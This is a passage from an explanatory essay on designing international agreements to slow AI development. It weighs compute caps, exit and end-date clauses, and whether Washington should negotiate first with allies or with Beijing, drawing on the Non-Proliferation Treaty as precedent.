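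His example is a cap on the computing power used to train an AI. Members would raise the cap in steps as the risks came under control, but any method of deciding when to raise it would worry someone.

If the agreement has no end date or withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, lets a government leave only with every other member's consent or in narrow circumstances. Finke expects opinions about AI to change faster than opinions in most areas of policy, so governments will want an easier exit and are more likely to break the rules if they don't have one.

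A fixed end date may be worse, because developers who expect the agreement to lapse can use the time before then to prepare for a faster race. They could buy chips, collect data and improve their algorithms, all of which a cap on training runs might allow. If a company saved up enough chips for a run ten times the size of the cap, it could start that run as soon as the agreement ended. Its competitors would expect this and prepare too. A government that thought itself bad at preparing might refuse to join, even if it trusted every other member to obey the cap until the last day. Inspections can't remove this fear, because these preparations would comply with the agreement.

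Members could instead raise the cap when a council of experts judged that the risks had fallen enough. But governments may disagree with the experts about which risks count. They might see the council's power as a loss of sovereignty and stay out of the agreement.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Members could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

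This plan delays the argument about exit conditions until everyone knows more, but it gives an advantage to whichever government is most prepared to race after five years. That government could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to lapse. The reverse rule, keeping the cap until all members agree to raise it, would let the leader block everyone else from advancing. American partners would probably worry more about the agreement ending too early, and China about it ending too late.

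### Partners first or rivals first

Amodei's plan begins with companies, then moves to democratic governments and finally to authoritarian ones, although he doesn't insist on that order. The best argument for starting with partners is that the United States has enough of a lead to begin without China. *America First*, a Substack essay, describes the United States as the only country able to build a frontier model, and so asks whether it could set the pace alone. Washington could order inspections of American data centres without negotiating with anyone. It could also learn which inspection methods work before asking China to accept them.

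The main weakness of this order is that it depends on a lead that shrinks while the partners wait. China might see the slowdown as a chance to catch up, like the laggard in the model by Roussel and colleagues. If China instead concluded that the coalition meant to contain it, it would have even less reason to join. By the time the partners invited China, they would have written the rules without it, and they might still be refusing to sell it chips.

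The other order would start with Washington and Beijing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes this approach, and so does the plan from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues presented in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The best argument for this order is that it removes the reason Johnson gave for refusing. If China were bound too, an American company could slow down without handing China the lead, and a law covering every American developer would be easier to pass.

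Kokotajlo's plan would later add every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all could check on one another. To ease fears about how the agreement might end, members would commit to destroying the computing power they had added since it began if it collapsed. Neither side could then gain by filling new data centres with chips in preparation for its end. Each side could hold a switch that disabled the other's new chips, or they could build new data centres in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

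The main weakness of starting with rivals is that the two governments that trust each other least would have to make the hardest bargain first. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". American allies might also fear that Washington would make decisions that affect them without consulting them. Under the plan, China might build data centres in Canada, where they would be demolished if the agreement failed.

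The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how efforts to reassure a partner without alarming a rival can go wrong. Washington gave up the Multilateral Force partly because Moscow objected to it, and West Germany was slow to sign the treaty, doing so only after Washington and Moscow had changed the terms to suit it. Washington could therefore negotiate with a rival first and still bring in a worried partner, as long as it left room to change the terms.

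The best order for bringing in partners and rivals probably depends on the restriction. Washington and Beijing can agree on hotlines and narrow military limits without asking their partners to give anything up. A limit on the speed of AI development is harder to agree on, but American developers could adopt one before China joined. Washington would alarm China less if it announced from the start which chip controls it would relax and what inspectors would have to confirm first. The controls would then give China a reason to join while still protecting the American lead. American partners might object that nobody can easily take back a chip once China has it, so Washington could release the chips in small batches and stop if inspectors found cheating.
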